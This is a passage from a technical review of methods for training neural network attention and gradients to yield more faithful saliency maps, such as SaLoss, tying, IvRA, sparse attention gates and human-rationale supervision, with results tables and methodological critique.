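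σᵢ = (1 − d) + d Σⱼ σⱼ / (number of links of j)

with d = 0.85, for ten rounds or until the scores settle. Dividing by their total gives the target.

If only adjacent words are linked in the text "dull but clever", the score of "but" settles at 1.46 and the other two at 0.77, so the target is about (0.26, 0.49, 0.26). "But" is the least informative word about the reviewer's opinion, yet it gets the most weight because it is in the middle. In a longer sentence without repeated words, all words except those near the ends have the same number of links, so the target is almost flat. A word that recurs in different places has more links and gets more weight.

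The auxiliary loss, SaLoss, is λ times KL(α ‖ t), the divergence in the second row of the table, where t is this target and α is the last-layer attention from BERT's classification token, averaged over heads. Chrysostomou and Aletras fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, news topics and tweets, and two related transformers on clinical trial abstracts and reading comprehension. To test faithfulness, they deleted tokens in order of importance, 5% of the text at a time, until the prediction changed. The right-hand columns of the next table give the fraction deleted (lower is better).

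| Chrysostomou and Aletras | F1: usual | F1: SaLoss | Attention: usual | Attention: SaLoss | Integrated gradients: usual | Integrated gradients: SaLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| News topics | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Clinical trials | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
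| Tweets | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

They also tested input times gradient and attention multiplied by its gradient. SaLoss did better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, with little or no loss of accuracy. The exception was attention on news topics, where SaLoss did clearly worse.

The gains are surprisingly broad for such a weak loss. The best λ was 0.001 or 0.0001, so a divergence of 0.63 would add at most 0.0006 to the total loss, whereas a correct prediction made with 95% confidence adds 0.05. The loss acts only on attention, yet integrated gradients improved on every data set. Perhaps the trained models rely on fewer words, or perhaps they change their predictions more readily whichever words are deleted. Deleting random tokens from the inputs of models trained with and without the loss would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper gives only one set of figures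 for random deletion. Chrysostomou and Aletras also chose λ using the same deletion test on development data, but did no such search for the ordinary models.

A second test trained a new classifier on only the fifth of the tokens with the most attention (a tenth for clinical trials). With SaLoss, its F1 score rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on film reviews and from 0.48 to 0.53 on tweets, with no significant gain on the other three data sets. A uniform target gave only 0.82 and 0.43, so the TextRank scores did contribute to the gains. But a new classifier can do well on words that the original model never used, so this test measures how informative the highlighted words are, not whether the model relied on them.

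### The model's own saliency map as the target

The more ambitious proposal takes the target from the network itself, for example from input times gradient:

tᵢ = |∇f(xᵢ) · xᵢ| / Σⱼ |∇f(xⱼ) · xⱼ|

Training attention to match a gradient saliency map requires one extra backward pass per batch if a stop-gradient is applied to the map. Without the stop-gradient, the update must also account for how each parameter θ affects the map. Because the map contains the derivative ∂f/∂x, this requires second derivatives, ∂²f/∂θ∂x. Software computes them by backpropagating through the backward pass, which takes more time and memory. Integrated gradients would multiply the computation in either case, because each map requires many gradients.

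The target also changes as the weights change. In the earlier example, the attention head has weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and values of 0.1 and 5, so its tokens contribute 15% and 85% of the output. If training sets the weights to 0.15 and 0.85 and the values stay the same, the contributions become 0.015 and 4.25, which makes the new target 0.004 and 0.996. Matching that target would put nearly all the attention on the second token.

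This would raise the task loss, because the output has jumped from 0.59 to about 4.27. The other way to reach agreement is to change the values. The weights equal the shares of the output only if every token that receives attention has a value of the same size. But if both values are 0.59, the output is 0.59 whatever the weights are. So in this head, perfect agreement means that either one token gets all the attention or the weights make no difference. The exception is when the values have opposite signs, because the weights then still affect the output. A full network can also reach agreement in other ways, because a saliency map traces importance back to the words through many layers.

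The two maps can also agree by becoming uniform. If every word gets equal attention and contributes equally, the matching loss is zero and the heat map is useless. The task loss may not prevent this, since equal weights lowered the F1 of Wiegreffe and Pinter's news classifier by only 0.004. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) saw attention settle on equal weights even without a matching loss, because the parameters that produce the scores had started out too small. A stop-gradient gives only partial protection, because the saliency map still changes as the network does. Anyone testing the proposal should therefore report how concentrated both maps are.

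### Few direct tests

Very few published experiments train attention towards a gradient map. The closest is *Image captioning with weakly-supervised attention penalty* (2019), in which a captioning network attends to parts of an image as it generates each word. The loss trains this attention to match a map from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to find the image regions that raised a class's score. The paper reports that the penalty can improve both captions and attention maps. However, the gradients come from the network that processes the image, so the target may show where that network detected a dog, but it doesn't show what led the caption generator to produce the word "dog".

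*Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification* (2023) builds its target by adding as much noise as possible to each word without changing the meaning of the sentence. A word should get more attention if only a little noise can be added to it. The paper reports better accuracy on several classification tasks, including with transformers.

Better accuracy doesn't show that attention more closely reflects what the network used. In *Attention Meets Perturbations* (2020), adding random noise to attention during training gave good classification results but significantly lowered the correlation between attention and gradients. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) found that training attention on human rationales also moved it closer to the model's own word attributions, although the loss did not include this objective.

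The best evidence of what happens when a network is trained to make its own saliency maps agree comes from an experiment without attention. In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on three tabular datasets of bank, housing and electricity data. Their loss rewards correlation between two maps of the same network, one from plain gradients and one from integrated gradients, and both maps change during training. Attribution methods that the loss doesn't use, such as LIME, serve as a check.

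On the housing data, the two guided methods ordered pairs of features the same way 96% of the time, up from 87%. Agreement between the two held-out methods, LIME and SmoothGrad, rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and all the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

Schwarzschild and colleagues had expected the loss to make the networks closer to linear. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, and the easiest way to make that average equal the plain gradient is to keep the gradient constant along the path. Near-linearity would also explain the held-out result, because attribution methods tend to agree on a linear model. If so, the maps improve because the network has become simpler to describe. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that consensus among attribution methods does not inherently make a model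 more interpretable.

A smoother network may not have more robust attention maps, though. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) found that a network's curvature explains how well gradient maps withstand small changes to the input, but not how well attention maps do. The robustness of attention maps depends on how concentrated the attention can become.

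### Regularising the hidden states

If mixing between words causes the disagreement, a developer can reduce the mixing and leave the attention weights to the task. Tutek and Šnajder did this in bidirectional LSTM classifiers with a loss they call tying. For hidden state hᵢ and word vector eᵢ in a text of T words,

tying loss = (δ/T) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − eᵢ‖²

where δ sets the strength. Each state may still carry context, but it pays for moving away from its own word. After training, they replaced the attention weights with equal weights or shuffled them at random. The table gives F1 scores, in points out of 100, and the falls that followed, averaged over five runs.

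| Tutek and Šnajder | F1: usual | F1: tied | Fall, equal weights: usual | Fall, equal weights: tied | Fall, shuffled: usual | Fall, shuffled: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 84.2 | 83.5 | 2.8 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 18.0 |
| Full film reviews | 88.3 | 87.1 | 10.0 | 56.2 | 13.4 | 43.3 |
| News topics | 95.9 | 95.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
| Newsgroup posts | 90.9 | 91.4 | 9.8 | 39.7 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
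| Anaemia diagnoses | 92.4 | 91.3 | 21.6 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 27.6 |

The tied networks depend much more on their attention weights. This partly answers Jain and Wallace's complaint that shuffling the weights often changes the output little. A second auxiliary loss, which trains the network to predict hidden words from their context, had a similar effect on most data sets.

A prediction can depend on an attention weight even if the weight doesn't describe the word at that position, so Tutek and Šnajder also passed each hidden state through the classifier by itself. In the ordinary news classifier, a single state gave the predicted class an average probability of 0.887. Most states already contained the prediction for the whole text, much like the attention head whose values are all equal. Tying lowered the average to 0.615. A loss that makes attention match each state's contribution could push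 the network back towards the equal values that tying removes.

The benefit may shrink in deeper networks. In a preliminary experiment on full film reviews, shuffling lowered the tied network's score by 43.3 points with one LSTM layer and by 21.3 with three. The ordinary network's score fell by 13.4 points with one layer and by 1.4 with three.

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, tested whether the same regularisers make saliency methods agree with one another. They compared integrated gradients with three other methods, none of which was attention, on the LSTM and on DistilBERT, a small transformer. Besides tying, they tried a penalty on conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean state of the text. The table gives the average correlation between methods.

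| Jukić and colleagues | LSTM: usual | LSTM: conicity | LSTM: tied | DistilBERT: usual | DistilBERT: conicity | DistilBERT: tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjectivity | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Question types | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Full film reviews | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

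Tying raised agreement in every case, but the conicity penalty did little for the transformer on two of the four data sets. F1 fell by at most 0.03, partly because Jukić and colleagues chose the strongest regularisation that kept it within three points of the ordinary model's score on validation data. They acknowledge that agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if most of the methods are close to the truth.

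They measured agreement with Pearson's correlation because rankings overstate small differences. In their example, two methods give "great" by far the highest score in a seven-word sentence but rank the six unimportant words in opposite orders. Kendall's tau, which compares only the rankings, is −0.43, while Pearson's correlation is 0.99. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that irrelevant words added this kind of noise to their own rankings.

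Jukić and colleagues also found that the saliency methods agreed least on the texts that a network learns most easily, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.34, compared with 0.36 to 0.50 on ambiguous texts. They suggest that an easy text contains so many clues that small changes hardly affect the prediction, which leaves little signal for gradient methods. A self-attribution target computed from gradients may therefore become less reliable as training makes more texts easy.

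### Training the gradients instead

Saliency maps can also be improved without involving attention. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) introduced a method that computes the gradient for every input feature at each training step and masks the features with the lowest gradients. It adds to the loss the KL divergence between the network's predictions on the original and masked inputs, weighted by λ = 1. The network learns to ignore features that already had little influence, so their gradients shrink towards zero.

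For images, the method replaced half the pixels with random values. For text, it replaced 60% to 80% of the words, each with the nearest important word before it. The method used twice the memory, and one pass through a standard image data set took 75 seconds instead of 24.

With an LSTM classifier on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.200 to 0.240 for plain gradients and from 0.265 to 0.306 for integrated gradients. Sufficiency improved from 0.042 to 0.013 for plain gradients and from 0.054 to 0.002 for integrated gradients. Accuracy rose from 88.9% to 89.8%. Gains were smaller on e-SNLI and negligible on a fact-checking data set.

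The masking in training resembles the sufficiency test, so some of the gain comes from training on inputs like those in the test. This also brings saliency guided training closer than most methods to meeting the requirement in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model be trained on such altered inputs.

The evidence for transformers is poor. Ismail and colleagues built artificial time series in which they knew the informative features, and compared each saliency map's precision with that of a random map. For a convolutional network, the precision of integrated gradients rose from 0.233 above random to 0.291. For a transformer, it fell from 0.061 to 0.044, and precision got worse for five of the six saliency methods. The paper reports that recall improved for transformers, but its averages fell for four of the six methods.

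Torres Figueroa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Learning Paradigm for Interpretable Gradients*, trained image classifiers so that their gradients would resemble the cleaner-looking maps from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation computes gradients as usual but sets negative ones to zero at each activation function. This discards evidence against a class, so a clean map can be incomplete. A stop-gradient keeps the guided map fixed, but the ordinary gradient is part of the loss, so training still needs second derivatives. Each step takes five passes through the network instead of two.

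With a ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 73.4% to 72.9%. Multiplying an image by its Grad-CAM map, which darkens the unimportant parts, reduced the model's confidence by 28.1%, down from 30.2%. With a MobileNet, this drop shrank from 44.6% to 40.9%, and accuracy rose by three points. Both networks did slightly worse on a test that deletes the most important pixels first. The ResNet-18 results hardly changed when Torres Figueroa and colleagues raised λ from 0.001 to 10. They report no repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be chance.

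Newer methods mostly aim to improve the target. *Learning to Look* (2025) uses a separate vision-language model to mark the relevant part of each image, then trains an image classifier so that its saliency map matches the marked part. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to produce the target. This network searches for a small, smooth region that lets the classifier recognise the object, and without which the classifier can't recognise it. The classifier then learns to match its Grad-CAM map to that region.

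This design addresses the problems of a self-attribution target in several ways. The two networks take turns training, with one frozen while the other learns, so neither has a target that changes in the same step. The classifier trains alone at first so that it doesn't learn from arbitrary masks, and a penalty on large regions discourages a uniform map. Hong and colleagues report higher accuracy than six other methods, including saliency guided training, on two photo datasets. They also report better sufficiency and comprehensiveness, but the mask network's objective closely resembles those two measures.

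*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) trains vision transformers to keep their attribution maps the same when the image is flipped. The stability score rose from 0.14 to 0.27 for one model and from 0.15 to 0.23 for a larger one, while accuracy fell slightly. A uniform map would be perfectly stable under flipping, so the paper also checks how the prediction changes as the highlighted regions are added or deleted.

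## Can attention be trained for an interpretability criterion instead of a map?

Attention trained on a saliency map inherits the map's errors, and nobody has an error-free map for a real network. A developer can instead train directly for a property that a good explanation should have. Xie and colleagues did this with the tests researchers use to grade explanations, such as comprehensiveness. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained language models to use as few attention connections as possible, because a small computation should be easier to follow.

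### Losses built from explanation tests

The framework of Xie and colleagues, IvRA, first reduces a transformer's many heads to one number per token. Each head has learned factors that strengthen or weaken individual entries of its query and key vectors. Averaging the dot products over all the queries gives each token a score ψ in that head. Leaving out the normalisation at each stage, the heat map is

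r = Σ_ℓ b_ℓ Σₕ aₕ ψₕ

where aₕ is a learned coefficient for head h and b_ℓ one for layer ℓ. In training, the factors on individual entries reduced the losses most and the layer coefficients least. Nothing in these formulas passes r back into the prediction, so r summarises the network's attention but is not itself something the network uses.

Four losses are available. Let p(x) be the model's probability for its predicted class on the full text. For comprehensiveness, the loss is

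max(0, μ − log p(x) + log p(x without the highlighted tokens))

With μ = 1, it reaches zero once removing the tokens cuts the probability to about 37% of its original value. A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 leaves a loss of 0.54. For sufficiency, the loss is

max(0, μ + log p(x) − log p(highlighted tokens alone))

with μ = 0.1. This asks for more than the sufficiency measure does, because it reaches zero only if the model is about 10% more confident with the highlighted tokens alone than with the whole text.

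Simulatability is how well a second network, the student, can predict the first network's answers after learning from its heat maps. The student sees the maps during training but not during testing. Its loss combines its prediction errors with the divergence between the two networks' maps. Each update trains the student for one step, then adjusts the first network's attention parameters according to how well the updated student performs.

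Consistency means that texts with similar internal representations should get similar maps. For two texts with average hidden states H₁ and H₂, the loss is

KL(r₁ ‖ r₂) / (‖H₁ − H₂‖ + ε)

where ε prevents division by zero. A network could bring this loss to zero by giving every text the same map. The formula also compares the maps position by position, so two reviews that express the same opinion in their third and fortieth words count as inconsistent.

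The table gives results for ELECTRA on film reviews. The last column shows accuracy after training for each criterion; the ordinary model's accuracy is 95.4%. Sparsemax replaces softmax and can return exact zeros. For scores of 2.2 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, while sparsemax gives 1 and 0.

| Xie and colleagues | Average attention | Integrated gradients | IvRA, softmax | IvRA, sparsemax | Accuracy, % |
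|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability (higher is better) | 0.911 | 0.831 | 0.928 | 0.944 | 95.0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher) | 0.115 | 0.148 | 0.323 | 0.273 | 93.1 |
| Sufficiency (lower) | 0.157 | 0.147 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 95.2 |
| Consistency (higher) | 0.302 | 0.319 | 0.378 | 0.366 | 87.6 |

The rise in comprehensiveness from 0.115 to 0.323 is large but uncertain, at about 1.7 times its standard error over five runs. The evidence is stronger on the other two tasks, where comprehensiveness rose from 0.099 to 0.427 on sentence pairs and from 0.018 to 0.126 on question answering, both by more than twice the standard error.

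Each row describes models trained for that criterion alone, so no single model combines a comprehensiveness of 0.323 with a sufficiency of 0.040. When Xie and colleagues trained a model for several criteria together, it did worse on each criterion than a model trained for that criterion alone. Training for consistency interfered most with the other criteria and reduced accuracy the most, by 7.8 points on film reviews and 10.4 on question answering. They attribute the drop in accuracy to consistency having no direct connection with the task. Simulatability and sufficiency interfered least with each other, probably because short highlights help with both.

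### The circularity objection

IvRA's training loss measures nearly the same thing as its reported score, while integrated gradients is not optimized for that score. The comparison would still be fair if the network were fixed, because searching for the highlight with the highest comprehensiveness would find the tokens whose removal lowers that network's confidence most. But IvRA also changes the network, which can raise the score without improving the highlight.

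A classifier that is 95% confident on complete texts but only 50% confident whenever any word is missing would have a comprehensiveness of 0.45 for every possible highlight, including a random one. That beats every method in the table. Its sufficiency would also be 0.45, which is very poor, so reporting both measures for the same model would reveal the problem. A classifier that stays 95% confident on any fragment would have the opposite problem, with a perfect sufficiency of 0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.

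The comprehensiveness loss could well encourage the first kind of behaviour. Selecting the top-scoring tokens is a yes-or-no step with no useful gradient. Unless the software substitutes an approximate gradient, the loss trains the network's response to missing tokens but doesn't directly train the heat map's selection of them. Removing random tokens from the trained models' inputs would show how much of the gain comes from that response alone, but Xie and colleagues' comparison tables don't include random highlights.

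The choice of training settings may also have inflated the scores. Comprehensiveness for Llama-2 on film reviews ranged from 0.205 to 0.325 across 16 combinations of learning rate and decay, and the main results use the highest value.

As a check independent of the losses, Xie and colleagues compared the heat maps with human rationales for film reviews, which no version of IvRA had been trained on. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged attention from an ordinary model scored 0.68. The models trained for sufficiency and simulatability scored higher, at 0.72 and 0.78, while those trained for comprehensiveness and consistency scored lower, at 0.62 and 0.53. Poor agreement with people doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Testing that would require attribution methods that played no part in the training.

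### Training on the deletions

Even when nobody has trained for deletion tests, a model's confidence may fall only because a text with gaps is unlike its training data, as Bastings and Filippova noted. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out how large this mismatch is. Models such as BERT learn to fill in masked tokens, but usually with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked, while deletion tests mask up to 100%. Fine-tuning can also erase what the models learned about the mask token.

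An earlier remedy was to remove the highlighted tokens from the data and retrain. This takes a lot of compute, and it tests a new model rather than the one being explained. Madsen and colleagues changed the fine-tuning instead. They left half of the texts in each batch intact and masked tokens in the other half, drawing a masking rate between 0% and 100% for each text.

The target for a masked text is still its correct label, so the network learns to predict that label as well as it can from the remaining words. If its performance falls when particular words are missing, those words probably contained evidence. IvRA also trains its network on texts without their highlighted tokens, but its comprehensiveness loss rewards the network for losing confidence on them. Training on texts with deletions is therefore not enough to show that a drop in confidence reflects missing evidence, because the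 drop also depends on what the network learned to do with those texts.

The test masks the highest-scoring tokens (the top 10%, for example), recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks another 10%, and continues until nothing is left. Recomputing the scores matters when evidence is redundant. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "boring", masking either word may change little, but once one is gone the other becomes important. An explanation counts as faithful only if performance falls further than it does with random masking. The classifier that does badly whenever any tokens are masked would fail this test, since random masking affects it just as much.

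A text of 20 tokens has about a million possible masking patterns, so the network will have been trained on very few of them. Madsen and colleagues therefore check whether the network's internal activations on texts masked by an explanation look like those on randomly masked texts. This check can detect a mismatch but cannot prove there is none.

They applied the method to RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, on 16 classification data sets. Explanations that work by masking tokens became consistently more faithful and generally did better than gradient methods. One of these explanations searches for the masking order that reduces the model's performance most, so it directly optimises the faithfulness score. This circularity is harmless because the search changes only the explanation, not the network.

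*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, to which Madsen also contributed, applies this idea to pretraining instead of fine-tuning. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model that learns to restore masked tokens in blocks of text, with anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked. The mask token therefore comes to represent missing information. An ordinary language model, which predicts each token from the complete preceding text, has no such token, so removing a word from its input has no agreed meaning.

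The paper defines a token's importance as

αᵢ = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

where ℓ is the output's score before the softmax. For its displayed explanations it uses integrated gradients, starting from the mask token's vector. It describes the path from there to the real token as a series of states the model was trained on, but that holds only for the two ends. Training never includes a vector halfway between the mask and the word "film", so the gradients in between may still be unreliable.

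Training on deletions also doesn't guarantee that the scores predict what larger deletions will do. In the review with "dull" and "boring", each word could have an importance score near zero even though masking both would reverse the prediction. The paper treats the accuracy of such predictions as a separate requirement. Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but that comparison covers all of its interpretability constraints, not just the masking.

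### Training for few connections

Softmax gives every available token at least a little weight, so a trace of a transformer's computation soon includes every token. Penalising the total weight would achieve nothing, because the total is always 1. Draye and colleagues instead put a gate on each connection, following earlier work on world models. The gate Aᵢⱼ from position j to position i is open (1) with probability σ(qᵢ · kⱼ) and otherwise closed (0), where σ converts any number into a probability. The output at position i is then

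outputᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

The softmax weights α stay unchanged, so the remaining weights may sum to less than 1, and a head can pass on nothing. Training penalises the expected number of open gates. For example, three gates with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 of being open count as 1.5 open gates.

Most auxiliary losses have a fixed weight λ, and the developer finds out afterwards how much accuracy it cost. Draye and colleagues set the acceptable cost in advance:

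minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to prediction loss ≤ τ

Training minimises the number of open gates plus λ × (prediction loss − τ), where τ is the limit on the prediction loss. λ multiplies the prediction loss, not the auxiliary one, and is adjusted during training. When the prediction loss rises above τ, λ increases and training focuses more on improving the predictions. When the loss is below τ, λ falls and training closes more gates.

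They applied this to pretrained models and added another loss that keeps the predictions close to the original model's. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, kept 0.22% of its connections, and OLMo, with 7 billion, kept 0.44%. On 64-token passages, a GPT-2 head keeps fewer than ten connections on average. The paper describes the original pretraining loss as retained, though it rose slightly. The loss was allowed to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 for OLMo, and both models ended within 0.01 of these limits. OLMo's increase of 0.04 means that its perplexity, the effective number of tokens it is choosing between, rose by about 4%.

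OLMo was trained on passages of only 512 tokens. In a preliminary test with a context of 8,192 tokens, a sparse Llama model with 1 billion parameters found hidden facts about as often as a dense model fine-tuned on the same data. The sparse model scored 91.9% on one task and 92.2% on a second, while the dense model scored 91.8% and 92.5%.

To see whether the sparse models were easier to analyse, Draye and colleagues looked for circuits, the sets of components that produce a particular behaviour. They compared the model's outputs on a prompt and on an altered prompt that called for a different answer, then swapped in each component's activity from the altered prompt to measure how much that component mattered. Finally, they counted how many of the most important components they had to keep to preserve 90% of the model's preference for the right answer.

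When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, the dense model needed 61 heads and the sparse one 9. The sparse model's heads mostly showed a simple pattern in which each token attended to one earlier token at a fixed distance. On the other tasks, which included working out who receives a gift in a sentence with two names, sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

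Part of the drop in the number of connections is automatic, because a sparse model has so few to begin with. The drop in the number of heads is better evidence, since that number isn't part of the training loss. The circuit test also intervenes on the model instead of reading its attention weights, so it is less circular than IvRA's evaluation.

A second analysis traced how internal features of GPT-2 affect one another. On average, accounting for 90% of an effect required 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model than in the dense one. Each trace took minutes instead of hours. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80% of the effect of "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the dense model.

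However, the simpler circuits come from the sparse model and may not describe the original. The two models shared 40% to 50% of their most important heads. The overlap among individual connections was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly paired heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, because they wanted training to reorganise the computation, and they warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. Getting the benefit of simpler circuits therefore requires using the sparse model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune an already trained model as the method's main limitation. Fine-tuning took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo, each on a single processor.

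### Do sparse weights point to the right words?

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) had earlier found discouraging results in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*. They trained text classifiers with softmax or sparsemax attention, then compared the attention weights with gradients taken at the input words and at the internal vectors that the attention averages. The table gives the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau).

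| Meister and colleagues | Input words: softmax | Input words: sparsemax | Internal vectors: softmax | Internal vectors: sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full film reviews, LSTM | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Full film reviews, transformer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Newsgroup posts, LSTM | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Newsgroup posts, transformer | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Film-review sentences, LSTM | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
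| Film-review sentences, transformer | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

In five of the six cases, sparse attention was better at showing which internal vectors mattered. It was usually no better at showing which words mattered, and for the transformer it was worse on all three data sets, but the LSTM improved considerably on film-review sentences. When Meister and colleagues removed words one at a time instead of using gradients, the results moved slightly in both directions.

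They suggest that sparse attention makes a network spread information about each word over more of its internal vectors, but their own measurements don't support this well. On a scale from 0 (only one word influences a vector) to 1 (all words influence it equally), sparsemax lowered the average in five of the six cases, though usually by little. They also report a strong negative correlation between sparsity and how widely influence on the prediction is spread over the words, and take it to show that sparsity spreads influence more widely. With sparsity defined as in the paper, a negative correlation would mean the opposite. The study gives good reason not to assume that sparse attention identifies the important words, but only weak evidence that it makes a network harder to interpret.

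Xie and colleagues reply that this study did not use comprehensiveness or sufficiency, and they report that sparsemax did much better than softmax on sufficiency. However, IvRA uses sparsemax in the module that produces the heat map, so its results concern the advantages of a short highlight, not the effects of sparsity in the network's own attention.

Meister and colleagues study whether the weights in one layer rank the input words correctly, while Draye and colleagues study how many components take part in a behaviour, so their findings don't contradict each other. A circuit made of internal vectors can be small even if each vector contains information from many words. The one result relevant to both questions, that sparse weights match important internal vectors more closely, is consistent with the smaller circuits.

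The models also differ in where attention is sparse. In the LSTM classifiers, the encoder mixes information across words without restriction before the single sparse attention layer. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in every layer, which restricts the mixing itself. Suppose a head in the second layer attends only to position 5, where the first layer has added information from the word at position 2. A heat map of the second layer would highlight the wrong word. If the first layer is also sparse, position 5 has only a few incoming connections, so an analyst can trace the information back to position 2.

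In a large model, a word could still affect the output through many such paths. Even so, sparsity in every layer might bring attention closer to the saliency map over input words, but the experiments on circuits and internal features don't test this.

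## What happens when people supply the saliency map?

People can supply the target by marking the words that justify a label or by outlining the object in a photograph. A loss that pulls attention towards these marks trains plausibility directly. Ferreira and colleagues tested the separate question of whether the model then relies on the marked words. Most other studies test whether the marks make a model more accurate. Networks often learn shortcuts, such as words that happen to accompany one label in the training data, and researchers hope that human reasons will still hold when the data change.

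### Fourteen text tasks

Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, fine-tuned four small language models (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) on 14 tasks, with and without human rationales, using three random seeds each time. For a text of n tokens, let rᵢ be 1 if token i is in the rationale and 0 if not, and let αᵢ be its attention weight in the last layer. Their auxiliary loss is the binary cross-entropy

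attention loss = −(1/n) Σᵢ [rᵢ log αᵢ + (1 − rᵢ) log(1 − αᵢ)]

which they added to the task loss at full strength (λ = 1).

This loss treats each token as a separate yes-or-no question, but attention weights have to sum to 1. Suppose a person marked the second and third of four tokens, and attention is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The loss is 1.48. Its minimum is 0.35, reached when the two marked tokens each get half the attention, and it can't reach zero because they can't both have a weight of 1. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes attention to be even across the rationale, regardless of which marked word matters most.

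Average F1 improved in 8 of the 14 tasks for ModernBERT, in 7 for Pythia and in 6 each for BERT and GPT-Neo. Of the 56 combinations of task and model, 27 improved, 15 got worse and 14 changed by less than half a percent. Kamp and colleagues resampled their runs to get confidence intervals. The intervals exclude zero change for 10 of the 27 gains, five of them with BERT and none with GPT-Neo, and for 6 of the 15 falls. Intervals based on three runs are not very reliable, but overall the results suggest that the method helps in some cases and hurts in others.

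The 14 tasks are also limited in variety. They come from only six data sets, and eight of them involve deciding whether a sentence contains a certain kind of phrase or name, so the rationale is just that phrase or name. Changes on those eight stayed within about 5% in either direction.

The most encouraging result is in argument detection, where the model decides whether a sentence argues for or against something. Human rationales raised BERT's F1 by 14% on topics absent from its training data, from 0.69 to about 0.79, but by only 1% on familiar topics, from 0.81 to about 0.82. This nearly closed the gap between the two, as one would expect if BERT had been relying on the vocabulary of particular topics and the rationales discouraged it. But the other three models got 3% to 7% worse on new topics.

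The largest relative gain was 22%, for ModernBERT on hate speech. Its F1 rose from 0.50 to about 0.61, still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without rationales. Kamp and colleagues mostly used default training settings, so part of this gain may come from a poorly tuned baseline.

They had hoped that sufficiency would predict which rationales help, but it did not do so reliably. The reasoning was that if the marked words alone are enough for an ordinary model to give the right answer, they ought to be good guidance. For BERT, the rank correlation between a data set's sufficiency score and its gain was −0.49. This is in the expected direction, since lower sufficiency scores are better, but with six data sets it could easily be chance (p = 0.33). The other models showed little or no correlation. On individual texts the pattern was mostly reversed, with more accurate predictions on the tenth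 of texts with the worst sufficiency scores than on the tenth with the best.

Part of that reversal follows from how Kamp and colleagues calculate sufficiency, which uses the probability of the right label. A score of 0.6 requires that probability to be at least 0.6 for the full text, which means the model was right, while a score of −0.6 requires it to be at most 0.4. An extreme score therefore largely reflects whether the model had already got the answer right. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency measures how the rationale and its context interact, and is a poor guide to what to train on.

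For hate speech, training on every word that any annotator marked generally helped slightly more than training on only the words that all of them marked. The words they disagreed on seem to have carried some useful information.

### A small gain in natural language inference

An earlier paper, *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021), found a clearer benefit by studying one task with many more runs. Stacey, Belinkov and Rei trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from e-SNLI to decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, the premise describes a dog swimming towards the camera and the hypothesis describes a dog sleeping in his bed. The annotator explained that a dog cannot sleep while it swims, so the relevant words are "dog" and "swims" in the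 premise and "dog" and "sleeping" in the hypothesis.

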